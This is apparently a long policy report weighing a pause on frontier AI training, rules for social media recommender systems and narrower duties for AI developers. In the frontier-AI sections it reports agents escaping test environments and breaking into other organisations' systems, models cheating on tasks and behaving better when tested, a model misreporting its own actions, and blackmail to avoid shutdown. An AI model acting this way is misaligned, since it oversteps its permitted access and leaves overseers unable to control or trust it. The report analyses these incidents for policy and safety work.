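Much of the disagreement stems from different views of how hard alignment is. Belrose put the risk of existential catastrophe from misalignment at only 1 or 2 per cent, so in her view a moderate risk of tyranny outweighs it. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10 per cent risk of extinction as unacceptable and think developers are not on course to solve alignment. Belrose was optimistic because training software can read and adjust every weight in a neural network, which no parent or animal trainer can do with a brain. She thought training would almost always remove a hidden plan that did not improve the model's score.

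In 2026, models far more capable than GPT-4 broke into other organisations' systems, which makes that optimism harder to sustain. Yet researchers couldn't have studied this behaviour in GPT-4, which supports her point about learning from experiments. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* describes research by the UK AI Security Institute on models that cheat, for instance by breaking a task's rules. It suggests that cheating could become harder to detect as models improve. If so, experiments on larger models will become less useful for safety, because researchers can't correct faults they don't notice.

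### Overhang and the partial pause

Belrose's remaining objection is that a pause could create an overhang of unused computing power and methods, because chipmakers and researchers may continue to make progress while the law forbids large training runs. If a government then lifts the limit all at once, developers can put all these gains into a single run, and capability may jump too far for anyone to correct mistakes along the way. According to her figures, which PauseAI quotes, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 16 during a ten-year pause and 256 during a twenty-year pause.

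Those figures assume that chips would improve as fast as before, even though the law would have removed a main reason for buying better ones. Investment would probably fall, which would shrink the overhang but not eliminate it, because companies would still want chips to run the models they have. In response, PauseAI proposes halting relevant improvements in chips as well, and ending the pause only when developers know how to build advanced AI safely. Another remedy, which Elmore mentions, is to raise the permitted computation in small, scheduled steps so that nobody gets ten years of progress in one day. That would help a good deal if governments stuck to the schedule, but not if the pause collapsed.

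Stopping progress in chips would also hurt one of the world's most valuable industries and everyone whose pension depends on it. Advocates therefore have to choose between a pause that covers chips, algorithms and every country, which answers most of the objections, and a simple limit on training, which far more legislators will vote for.

Holden Karnofsky, a longtime funder of AI safety work who is married to the president of Anthropic, wrote in 2023 that the world would pause at once if it were up to him. His ideal pause would cover larger training runs, most production of the relevant chips and the algorithms that make models more capable in general. But he feared that campaigning for it might instead lead to a partial pause, such as a ban on large training runs in a few countries that left algorithms and hardware unrestricted. Careful developers would obey the ban while reckless ones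 went ahead. When it ended, progress might surge, the international race might be fiercer than before, and the public might think the advocates had raised a false alarm.

Even so, he didn't reject every partial pause. He thought a US law that limited training runs, with broad public support and the intention of waiting until science could bound the risks, would probably be good. He thought so even if enforcement was weak at first and the law did nothing about chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. An executive order that the next president would probably cancel was likely to be bad. Karnofsky said that he held both opinions with little confidence. For an advocate, the distinction is still useful, because it makes the durability of a law more important than its completeness. (At the time he preferred to build agreement around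 conditional pauses.)

### Computing power used after training

When the 2023 open letter and PauseAI's first thresholds were written, developers improved models mainly through larger training runs. Since then, they have also learned to improve results by using more computing power when the model is in use. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, attempt a problem a hundred times and choose the best attempt, or divide the work among many copies of itself. This doesn't count as training because it doesn't change the model's weights. A company could therefore obey a strict limit on training runs and still improve its results for years.

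A limit that took this objection seriously would have to cover several sources of progress:

| Source of improvement | What the limit would have to cover | PauseAI's proposal | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger pretraining runs | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁴ |
| More reinforcement learning on an existing model | FLOP added to the total for the original model | Through the conditions on computation and capability | Through the limit on total training FLOP |
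| Better algorithms | Some research and publication | Supports a halt, but expects enforcement to be difficult | Restricts research that advances towards superintelligence |
| More computation per answer | Large-scale use of existing models | Supports a halt to relevant improvements | Monitors large sets of chips but lets existing models run |

The last row is the hardest. Monitored facilities help, because inspectors at least know where the chips are. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors first determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. The two can be hard to tell apart in reinforcement learning, because while a model attempts a task, the chips do much the same work as when it answers a customer's question.

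Even if inspectors could perfectly distinguish training models from using them, restricting training wouldn't be enough. A large cluster that only runs existing models may be used to answer customers' questions or to work out how to build the next model, and the second use could defeat the pause. The law would therefore have to restrict automated AI research as well as training. To enforce it, inspectors would need to know what the models are working on, which means seeing a company's most valuable secrets. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of verification, and this access would make that problem worse.

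A limit on training could still be useful. A model that can't solve a problem in a hundred attempts may not solve it in a million, and a million attempts cost a lot of money. But the objection does mean that such a limit would buy less time, perhaps a lot less.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped in 2026

According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had first broken out of an isolated test environment, and OpenAI later acknowledged that they had also got into four other services. Anthropic found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests, and Meta disclosed a similar case. Anthropic's models didn't have to break out, according to Mondaq, because a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner had left them able to reach the internet.

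OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic halted cybersecurity tests with outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September, after another agent had got past its restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them that involved tools such as a web browser. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

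None of these pauses would satisfy PauseAI or MIRI, because the companies chose what to stop and when it was safe to resume, and the August pauses lasted weeks. The pauses show that a developer can stop important work at short notice and survive, which makes it harder to argue that a pause is technically impossible. They also support the worry about pausing alone, since OpenAI complained of losing ground to rivals whose standards it couldn't check. A treaty with inspections is supposed to make such checks possible.

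The companies paused reinforcement learning, tests and the use of tools, and the breaches happened while they were testing existing models. A law that only limited new training runs wouldn't have prevented the breaches unless it had come into force before the companies trained those models. This is a problem for advocates who take the July attack as the main reason for a pause, because the attack is better evidence for secure testing. It supports a pause mainly as a sign of what a more capable model might do.

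### The bills to ban superintelligence

Legislators on both sides of the Atlantic have since tried to legislate a halt, as Perrigo reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill by Sanders and Casar goes further than the company pauses in almost every respect. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' press release, a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would monitor frontier systems at every stage, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as resisting shutdown, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, would be a possible punishment for companies that broke the ban.

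The bill addresses some of the objections. Casar said it would immediately halt the development of AI that can replace people in building new AI, which addresses the main gap in a limit on training runs. It would also make international agreements and export controls part of US policy, though the US would begin the pause without waiting for other countries. By Scher and colleagues' estimate, a Chinese company would then catch up in about six months, so the US would have to negotiate quickly.

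The bill's definition of superintelligence may be too broad. According to MeriTalk, a summary of the bill covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could argue that some models already on the market fit that description. If a court agreed, the permanent ban would apply to products people use now, and the department would have to supervise their destruction. The sponsors may not intend this, but companies will raise it as an objection.

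Karnofsky's distinction suggests another weakness. A statute is harder to cancel than an executive order, but this bill has little support outside one wing of one party. The Los Angeles Times reported that employees of leading AI companies had endorsed it, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* says the sponsors wanted it to become a top priority if Democrats won both houses in November's midterm elections. Even then, it would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each house. The day before the sponsors' press call, Trump had told the United Nations that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

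Elmore had named politicisation as the greatest danger of public advocacy. In her example, Trump adopts the slogan and his opponents turn against it. Events in 2026 were closer to the reverse, but may have a similar effect on a bill that needs votes from both parties. The division isn't complete. Miotti notes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon signed the 2025 statement against superintelligence, and that Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies to stop if they were "building Frankenstein".

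Andrea Miotti's nonprofit, ControlAI, drafted the British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September. It would prohibit developing, deploying and operating superintelligence but would not pause advanced AI in general. Miotti rejects pacing, arguing that slowing the approach to superintelligence would do nothing about the threat of extinction. That seems too strong, since a slower approach would give safety researchers more time, but he is right that the extra time wouldn't help if they still had no solution at the end.

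Sobel's bill defines superintelligence by its effects, as an AI system that can seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can circumvent or disable the authorities. No chatbot now on sale clearly fits this definition, whereas some might fit one based on "a broad range of tasks". But a developer might learn that its system meets the definition only once the system exists, which is too late. Most of the bill's practical effect would therefore come from another part, which would have the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence. If ministers counted large training runs as precursors, the ban would resemble a pause.

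Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, the bill's second reading, its first full debate in the House of Commons, was set for 13 November 2026, and the bill was unlikely to get much further. Bills that individual MPs introduce without government backing rarely become law, though they can pressure ministers to write their own.

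## What regulating recommender systems would do

Rules for recommender systems could take effect much sooner than an international agreement on frontier training, because a platform can reorder its feed by changing a few numbers in a formula. It is harder to know which numbers to change, because a ranking that calms political arguments may not help a child who can't stop scrolling, and researchers have only recently begun to test alternative rankings on real feeds.

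### How software ranks a feed

A platform has far more posts than anyone could read, so a fast, simple program first picks out a manageable set of candidates, typically recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts that similar users liked from accounts the user doesn't follow.

A larger model then predicts how the user would react to each candidate. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of reaction in April 2023, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok reportedly predicted how long a user would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment on it.

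The third step turns these predictions into one score for each post:

score = (weight on likes × chance of a like) + (weight on comments × chance of a comment) + …

Finally, the software puts the posts with the highest scores at the top, usually after small adjustments such as spacing out posts from the same account. The model learns to predict reactions from data, but people at the company choose the weights, so a feed can serve its users badly even when every prediction is correct.

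Suppose a platform has three candidates for one user and counts only likes, with a weight of 1, and comments. The last column gives the share of similar users who would say, if somebody asked them, that they want more posts like this one. (The numbers are invented.)

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Score if comments weigh 1 | Score if comments weigh 5 | Want more like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
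| Guide to repairing a bicycle | 20% | 2% | 0.22 | 0.30 | 80% |
| Insult to the other party's voters | 8% | 10% | 0.18 | 0.58 | 30% |
| Friend's holiday photo | 14% | 2% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 60% |

The repair guide ranks first when comments weigh as much as likes, but when they weigh five times as much, the insult ranks first by a wide margin, even though the fewest people want it. The insult overtakes the guide at a weight of 1.5, where both score 0.23. The platform could put the guide back on top by adding the predicted survey answer to the score. With a weight of 1 on that answer and 5 on comments, the guide would score 1.10 and the insult 0.88. But few users answer surveys, whereas a platform collects likes and comments all day for free.

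In 2018, Facebook started giving comments more weight when ranking posts. Internal documents that a former employee leaked in 2021 record staff concerns that the change favoured divisive posts and gave politicians a reason to take more extreme positions.

Milli and colleagues tested whether something similar happened on Twitter. In February 2023, they asked each of 806 users about the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten newest tweets from accounts they followed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the user's political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how much tweets differ from one another, and researchers often call an effect of 0.2 small.) Users liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological one. Across all topics, however, they slightly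 preferred the ranked feed, so the example in the table exaggerates the conflict between what people click on and what they want.

*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) adds a controlled experiment in which the rankings changed as participants used them. A personalised ranking that rewarded engagement polarised participants more than a neutral one did. The experiment changed both features together, so legislators can't use it to decide whether to restrict personalisation or the reward for engagement.

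### Where each rule would act

A feed without profiling does not use personal data to make predictions. The usual version is the chronological feed, which makes no predictions and shows the newest post first. The insult would appear first only if it were the newest post. But a platform could also drop profiling and rank posts by how many comments they get nationwide, which would still favour the insult.

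The law's effect also depends heavily on whether it makes such a feed the default or only an option. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recruited active users of X (formerly Twitter) for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, when the platform let people choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The ranked feed was the default, and 76 per cent of the recruits were using it.

A duty to assess risks requires the company to estimate how its ranking affects children or elections, and an outside auditor to check the estimate. To do this well, the auditor would need to rerun the ranking with different weights and compare the results. The duty doesn't directly change any step, so even after a good audit, the feed stays the same unless a regulator can make the company act on the findings.

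Limits on addictive design apply to how a platform presents content after ranking it. Infinite scroll removes the end of the page, where a reader might have stopped, and autoplay starts the next video before the viewer has chosen it. A law could require a pause every twenty minutes or forbid notifications at night. Limiting autoplay might also improve the ranking, because a platform may record an autoplayed video as watched when the viewer had put down the phone.

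Duties towards minors apply some of these rules to children's accounts. To identify those accounts, the company has to ask adults to prove their age as well. Everyone loses some privacy, and determined teenagers may still get round the check.

Data access doesn't change the ranking but lets outsiders study it. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from a research centre at New York University, explains that a real-world experiment on a platform's features generally needs the platform's collaboration, which is rare. A browser extension can avoid that need by reordering posts on the user's computer, but it can't do this in phone apps, where people do much of their scrolling.

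Liability changes a company's incentives when it chooses its ranking weights. If a court can make it pay for harm to children, an extra hour that a thirteen-year-old spends watching at two in the morning becomes a possible cost as well as a source of advertising revenue. Liability doesn't specify which design would be lawful, so the company may improve its ranking, or it may add a warning label and hire more lawyers instead.

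### Experiments on live feeds

Researchers have changed people's feeds in two ways. The first is to switch users between the platform's ranking and a chronological feed. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues did this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, with Meta's cooperation (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Gauthier and colleagues did it on X in the summer of 2023 without the company's help.

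The second way is to rearrange the feed with a browser extension. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025), a language model identified posts on X that expressed contempt for political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. The extension then moved these posts down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 election. One favoured posts that showed compassion or reasoning, another did the same and also moved insults down, and a third added news from 95 credible outlets.

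| Experiment | Change to the feed | Sample and length | Political attitudes | Use of the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | About 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram users, 3 months | No significant change | Substantially less time and activity |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Chronological to ranked | 1,206 users, 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative on policy and current events | Engagement up 0.14 SD |
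| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranked to chronological | 3,759 users, 7 weeks | No significant change | Engagement down 0.06 SD, not significant |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 727 users, 7 days after a 3-day baseline | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | 529 users, 7 days after a 3-day baseline | 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party | No significant change |
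| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings, pooled | 9,386 users, up to 6 months | Polarisation down 0.03 SD | Facebook −0.37, Reddit −0.20 and X +0.32 minutes a day |

SD stands for standard deviation, and the degrees come from a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

### Effects on political attitudes

Guess and colleagues found that chronological feeds did not reduce polarisation, as some people had hoped they would. Participants saw fewer uncivil posts on Facebook, but 15.2 per cent more political content and 68.8 per cent more content from untrustworthy sources. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* concluded that chronological feeds may not improve social media. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) describes two companion experiments, in which researchers removed reshared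 posts or showed people less content from like-minded sources. Neither change affected polarisation.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that turning ranking off may have had no measurable effect on X, Facebook or Instagram because users kept following the people they had found through it. Users who switched X's ranking on began to follow conservative activists whose posts it had shown them. Their chronological feeds then contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those of users who had never switched. If this explanation is right, a chronological feed may do little for an adult who has spent ten years on a ranked one, but more for a child opening a first account.

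That explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may have reacted differently because of traits the researchers couldn't measure. The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents, on a platform whose ranking favoured conservative posts in 2023. Another owner could push a feed in another direction, so the finding is more useful as evidence that a ranking can change opinions than for predicting the direction of the change.

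Neither switch affected affective polarization, which is dislike of the other party's supporters, but both experiments that rearranged posts did. This is probably because Piccardi and colleagues targeted hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed removes useful and harmful recommendations alike. Participants in the reduced-hostility group saw 91 per cent less hostility than the comparison group. After a week, they felt about two degrees warmer towards the other party, which the researchers equate with undoing three years of rising animosity. But the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be close to zero.

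The larger trial by Stray and colleagues is better evidence for a small effect than for a big one. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees. That gap has grown by 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of growth. But only two of the five rankings significantly reduced the gap on their own, and the pooled results showed no increase in empathy or knowledge of the news and no decrease in support for political violence.

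Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking, since it would also cover phones and give people who write posts a reason to be less hostile. Both points are plausible, but researchers cannot test either with a browser extension. The sample is also a reason for caution. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, the analysis covers the 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and completed at least one survey. The researchers found no sign that the people who left were different, but people willing to have their feeds rearranged for six months are an unusual group.

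### Effects on wellbeing

Changing someone's feed can briefly affect their mood. In short surveys that Piccardi and colleagues placed in the feed, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower and their sadness nearly 4 points lower on a 100-point scale. The difference was no longer significant in the survey at the end of the experiment. Milli and colleagues' participants reported that the tweets in the ranked feed made them angrier, sadder and more anxious, but also happier.

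The longer experiments found no significant effect on wellbeing, either after seven weeks of a different feed on X or after up to six months of the alternative rankings. Participants who saw the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, perhaps because the new rankings showed them less of what they came for.

These experiments provide little evidence about children. Piccardi, Stray and Milli and their colleagues all recruited adults, and the participants on X in 2023 were about 50 years old on average. The experiments also didn't change autoplay, infinite scroll or notifications, so neither campaigners nor platforms can cite them as evidence of whether limits on addictive design would help teenagers.

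### Effects on time spent

Platforms have a financial reason to resist any ranking that makes people leave. Results conflict on how a chronological feed affects engagement. Guess and colleagues found that it substantially reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram. On X, the fall in engagement was small and may have been due to chance. A simulation, *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), suggests that the effect may vary even on one platform. In the simulation, a chronological feed reduced retweets by 1.5 per user on average but increased engagement in about a third of the months.

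Rearranging posts has less effect on how long people spend on the platforms. The biggest change that Stray and colleagues measured was about 22 seconds a day, and people spent slightly longer on X. The 2024 version of Piccardi and colleagues' paper reports no significant change in time spent, sessions or reposts. These results weaken the argument that a less hostile feed would ruin the platforms' business.

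People who want to regulate feeds have different goals. Someone worried about democracy can be pleased that a calmer feed keeps its audience, but a new ranking doesn't address the concern of a parent whose daughter still spends five hours a day on the feed. A bill that covers both concerns needs separate measures for each, and the experiments support the measures aimed at democracy much better than those aimed at reducing use.

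### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

The most serious accusation against engagement optimisation concerns Myanmar. In August 2017, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 people fled abroad. From surveys in refugee camps, the aid organisation Médecins Sans Frontières estimated that at least 6,700 people died by violence in the first month. Later estimates of the total range from 25,000 to 43,000.

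For many people in Myanmar at the time, Facebook was practically the whole internet, and posts on it had called the Rohingya vermin and invaders for years. United Nations investigators concluded in 2018 that Facebook had been a useful instrument for those spreading hatred. Facebook admitted that year that it hadn't done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. In 2022 Amnesty International went further, documenting that Facebook's systems had sometimes promoted hateful posts as well as failing to stop them. It blamed a business that profits when inflammatory material keeps people on the platform.

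The dispute is about how much the ranking contributed to the violence. Army personnel ran covert pages with large followings, and their followers would have seen many of the posts in a chronological feed too. Facebook employed very few moderators who could read Burmese, so reported posts stayed up. Hatred of the Rohingya is much older than Facebook, and the army had persecuted them before social media existed. Facebook gave comments more weight in its ranking in 2018, after the worst of the violence, so that change can't have been a cause, though Facebook already used engagement to rank posts.

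The public evidence shows that Facebook clearly carried incitement on a huge scale in Myanmar, and that its ranking probably spread some of it further. Facebook's own records could show how many people saw the worst posts because the ranking recommended them, which is one of the better arguments for giving researchers access to data. How many deaths a different ranking would have prevented in 2017 is unknown, and no experiment can test it. An advocate who attributes the whole massacre to an algorithm understates the army's responsibility.

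The Myanmar case also suggests that some rules would help more than others. Offering users there a feed without profiling would probably have achieved little. A serious risk assessment before Facebook expanded in a country with ethnic violence, followed by enough moderators who knew the language, might have done much more.

### Tournesol and ranking by considered judgement

If clicks are a poor guide to what people value, a platform could ask people what they want to see. Milli and colleagues tried this by ranking about twenty tweets for each person in their sample according to whether that person wanted to see more like them. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility towards the reader's opponents remained about as common as in Twitter's own ranking. When the researchers used hostility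 to break ties between tweets a person had rated equally, they got a calmer feed without filtering out the other side. People's stated wishes therefore also seem to need correcting, and someone has to decide how to do it.

Tournesol, a nonprofit project that the mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang co-founded, applies the idea to YouTube. Contributors compare two videos and say which one YouTube should recommend more, and by how much. They can also compare them on qualities such as reliability and importance. Software finds the scores that best fit each person's comparisons. If a contributor prefers a lecture on vaccines to a cookery video, and the cookery video to one about a celebrity feud, the lecture scores higher than the feud video even though she never compared those two.

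Tournesol combines the scores of all contributors to recommend videos, and it limits how much any one person can affect the result. The limit matters because fake accounts can easily push a video up an ordinary engagement ranking. Tournesol replaces the predicted likes and comments in the earlier example with something close to the last column.

Tournesol's contributors can judge only a tiny part of YouTube's catalogue because comparing two videos takes thought, and people who volunteer probably have unusual tastes. A ranking of what everybody should see more of also can't replace one that accounts for a viewer's own interests, such as learning the cello. Tournesol does show that engagement isn't the only signal available. A government could make such alternatives more useful, without choosing one itself, by requiring platforms to let users install an outside ranking.

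### European law in practice

The European Union's Digital Services Act already includes most of the measures described here. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must offer a version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, and must assess every year whether their design endangers minors, elections or public health. They must also reduce the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

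A platform can comply with such rules in ways that make little difference. Meta offered a feed without profiling, but its apps kept returning users to the personalised one. In October 2025, after the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to preserve its Dutch users' choice of feed.

The Commission's early enforcement of the act dealt mostly with matters peripheral to recommender systems. In 2024 it opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people with points for watching videos, and TikTok agreed to withdraw the rewards from the EU. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. Only the last has much to do with recommender systems, and it concerns research on them rather than how they operate.

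In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act. TikTok rejected the finding, which carried no penalty and came two and a half years after the act began to apply to the largest platforms. Advocates who support recommender rules because they can help children soon need to allow for delays of this length.

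The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would deal with addictive design and manipulative interfaces. It held a public consultation in 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so new duties are unlikely to take effect for several years.

### American laws and the California verdict

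In the United States, states have acted ahead of Congress. New York and California passed laws in 2024 that bar platforms from showing minors a feed based on the minors' personal data unless a parent consents. Children can still see posts from accounts they follow, so the laws mainly change which posts enter the feed and how the platform orders them. New York's law takes effect 180 days after its attorney general finalizes the rules she proposed in September 2025.

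NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta and Google, challenged California's law as a violation of free speech. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *August & September 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, report that a federal appeals court allowed the law to take effect while the case continues. In 2024, the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected speech, but it didn't decide whether the same protection covers software that simply responds to what users do, such as algorithms that optimise for engagement. The outcome of the California case may depend on that question.

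Lawsuits for damages have moved faster. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury set a $375 million penalty against Meta in a case that state prosecutors brought over harm to children.

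Six million dollars means little to companies of this size, but thousands of similar lawsuits are pending. If a thousand plaintiffs won as much, the companies would owe $6 billion, which might justify redesigning a feed. The verdict doesn't establish how feeds affect the average teenager, because the jury decided only that they contributed substantially to one woman's problems. Meta maintains that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

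The main legal obstacle is Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that protects platforms from liability for what other people post. The plaintiff's lawyers avoided it by attacking design features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. That distinction is open to challenge, because any harm from autoplay depends on the videos it plays, and uninteresting videos would presumably addict few people. In 2023, state and federal judges had allowed the addiction lawsuits to proceed despite Section 230. Goldman (2024), in *Court Dismisses School Districts' Lawsuits Over Social Media "Addiction"*, strongly disagreed with both rulings and doubted that they would survive an appeal.

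Associated Press' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing a jury verdict* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused Meta and YouTube a new trial in June and that both companies filed notices of appeal in July. If the companies win on Section 230, campaigners will need legislatures to achieve what the jury's verdict did. If they lose, every platform with an endless feed will have to consider how a jury would judge that feed.

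## What narrower rules for frontier developers would do

Rules for the companies that build frontier models fall between a pause and rules for recommender systems. A company could train its next model as long as it tested the model, let outsiders check the results, reported accidents, protected the weights and paid for damage. The strictest rules would also require a company to stop training under stated conditions. Critics doubt that anyone would enforce the stop once those conditions were met.

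### Five duties and what each would miss

A capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network. Developers also test how a model tends to behave. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests of its behavior, thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

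Tests can easily miss rare failures, a problem the researcher Joshua Clymer raises in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 100,000 tasks. A developer that tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no failures, but customers who give it a million tasks a day would see about ten. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

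Outside audits address a different problem, the risk that a company tests carelessly or reports its results too favourably. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working covertly against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Altman had promised evaluators the same access as employees, and thezvi argues that these terms fall short. A law could set the terms of access and let a regulator choose the auditor.

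Incident reporting can't prevent the first accident, but it can help other developers avoid a similar one. Its value depends on what counts as an incident. thezvi would include any attempt by a model to do something forbidden, even if a safeguard stopped it, because such near misses are the least harmful warnings available. A reporting requirement also works only with good monitoring, since companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed.

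Security standards protect a model's weights from theft. The research organisation RAND grades this protection in levels, and level 4 is meant to stop theft by people working for a government. Meeting level 4 would make it much harder for a hostile state to copy a company's best model and remove the safeguards. It would not stop a customer from misusing the model through an ordinary subscription.

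Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harms that no legislator thought of. It suits damage the company can pay for, such as the cost of repairing a network its agents broke into. As thezvi points out, this changes greatly when the possible damage has no limit, since no developer could compensate the victims of a pandemic. It is also legally unsettled who is liable when an autonomous system acts on its own, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026).

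A company could perform all five duties, get alarming test results, publish them and start training the next model the same afternoon.

### How a conditional pause works

A conditional pause closes that gap by attaching a consequence to the results. Whoever drafts one has to decide what triggers it, who measures the trigger, what work has to stop and what allows it to resume.

The trigger can be a capability, a missing safeguard or something a model has done. Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, suggested the third kind in September 2026, when he told the Human Rights Council that AI is too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off. The agents that attacked Hugging Face would have met the first condition. A behavioural trigger is easy to explain, but it takes effect only after the behaviour has occurred.

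The company can check for itself whether the trigger for a halt has been met, which is quick but invites wishful thinking, or an auditor or public agency can do it. The halt can cover one training run, all of the company's frontier training, or frontier training at every company. It should also cover the company's internal use of the model if the danger is that the model will help build its successor.

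To restart, a developer might have to pass the test it failed or make a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries in which accidents can kill many people have long used them. The developer sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects the two, and a reviewer looks for weaknesses. One objection is that people who have to argue that a system is safe will start to believe it, which makes the choice of reviewer at least as important as the document's format.

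### The argument for waiting for a trigger

In the 2023 debate in which Elmore and Belrose took opposite sides, another contributor argued that a conditional pause is better than an unconditional one. The contributor gave the example of autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. A developer would have to pause once its model could do, say, 80 per cent of the necessary subtasks with 80 per cent reliability. It could resume only after giving sufficient evidence that the associated risks wouldn't arise.

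The main advantage of narrower rules is that a pause would come later, when safety researchers would have more powerful models to study. It might also last longer, because governments would have more evidence of danger by then and be more willing to keep the pause in place. Society would learn from using the earlier models, which would help most with misuse. More people would support narrower rules, since few would defend building a system that is plausibly very dangerous, and no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

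The contributor agreed with Elmore that a plain pause is easier to explain, since a campaigner gets about five words of the public's attention. An unconditional pause is also harder to game and less likely to come too late. To keep a conditional pause from coming too late, the contributor proposed a cautious trigger, such as a model passing ten of the replication tasks then in use. The contributor also argued that the leading companies cared enough about safety not to game the trigger. OpenAI's Superalignment project, a large commitment to alignment research, was cited as part of the evidence, but OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024.

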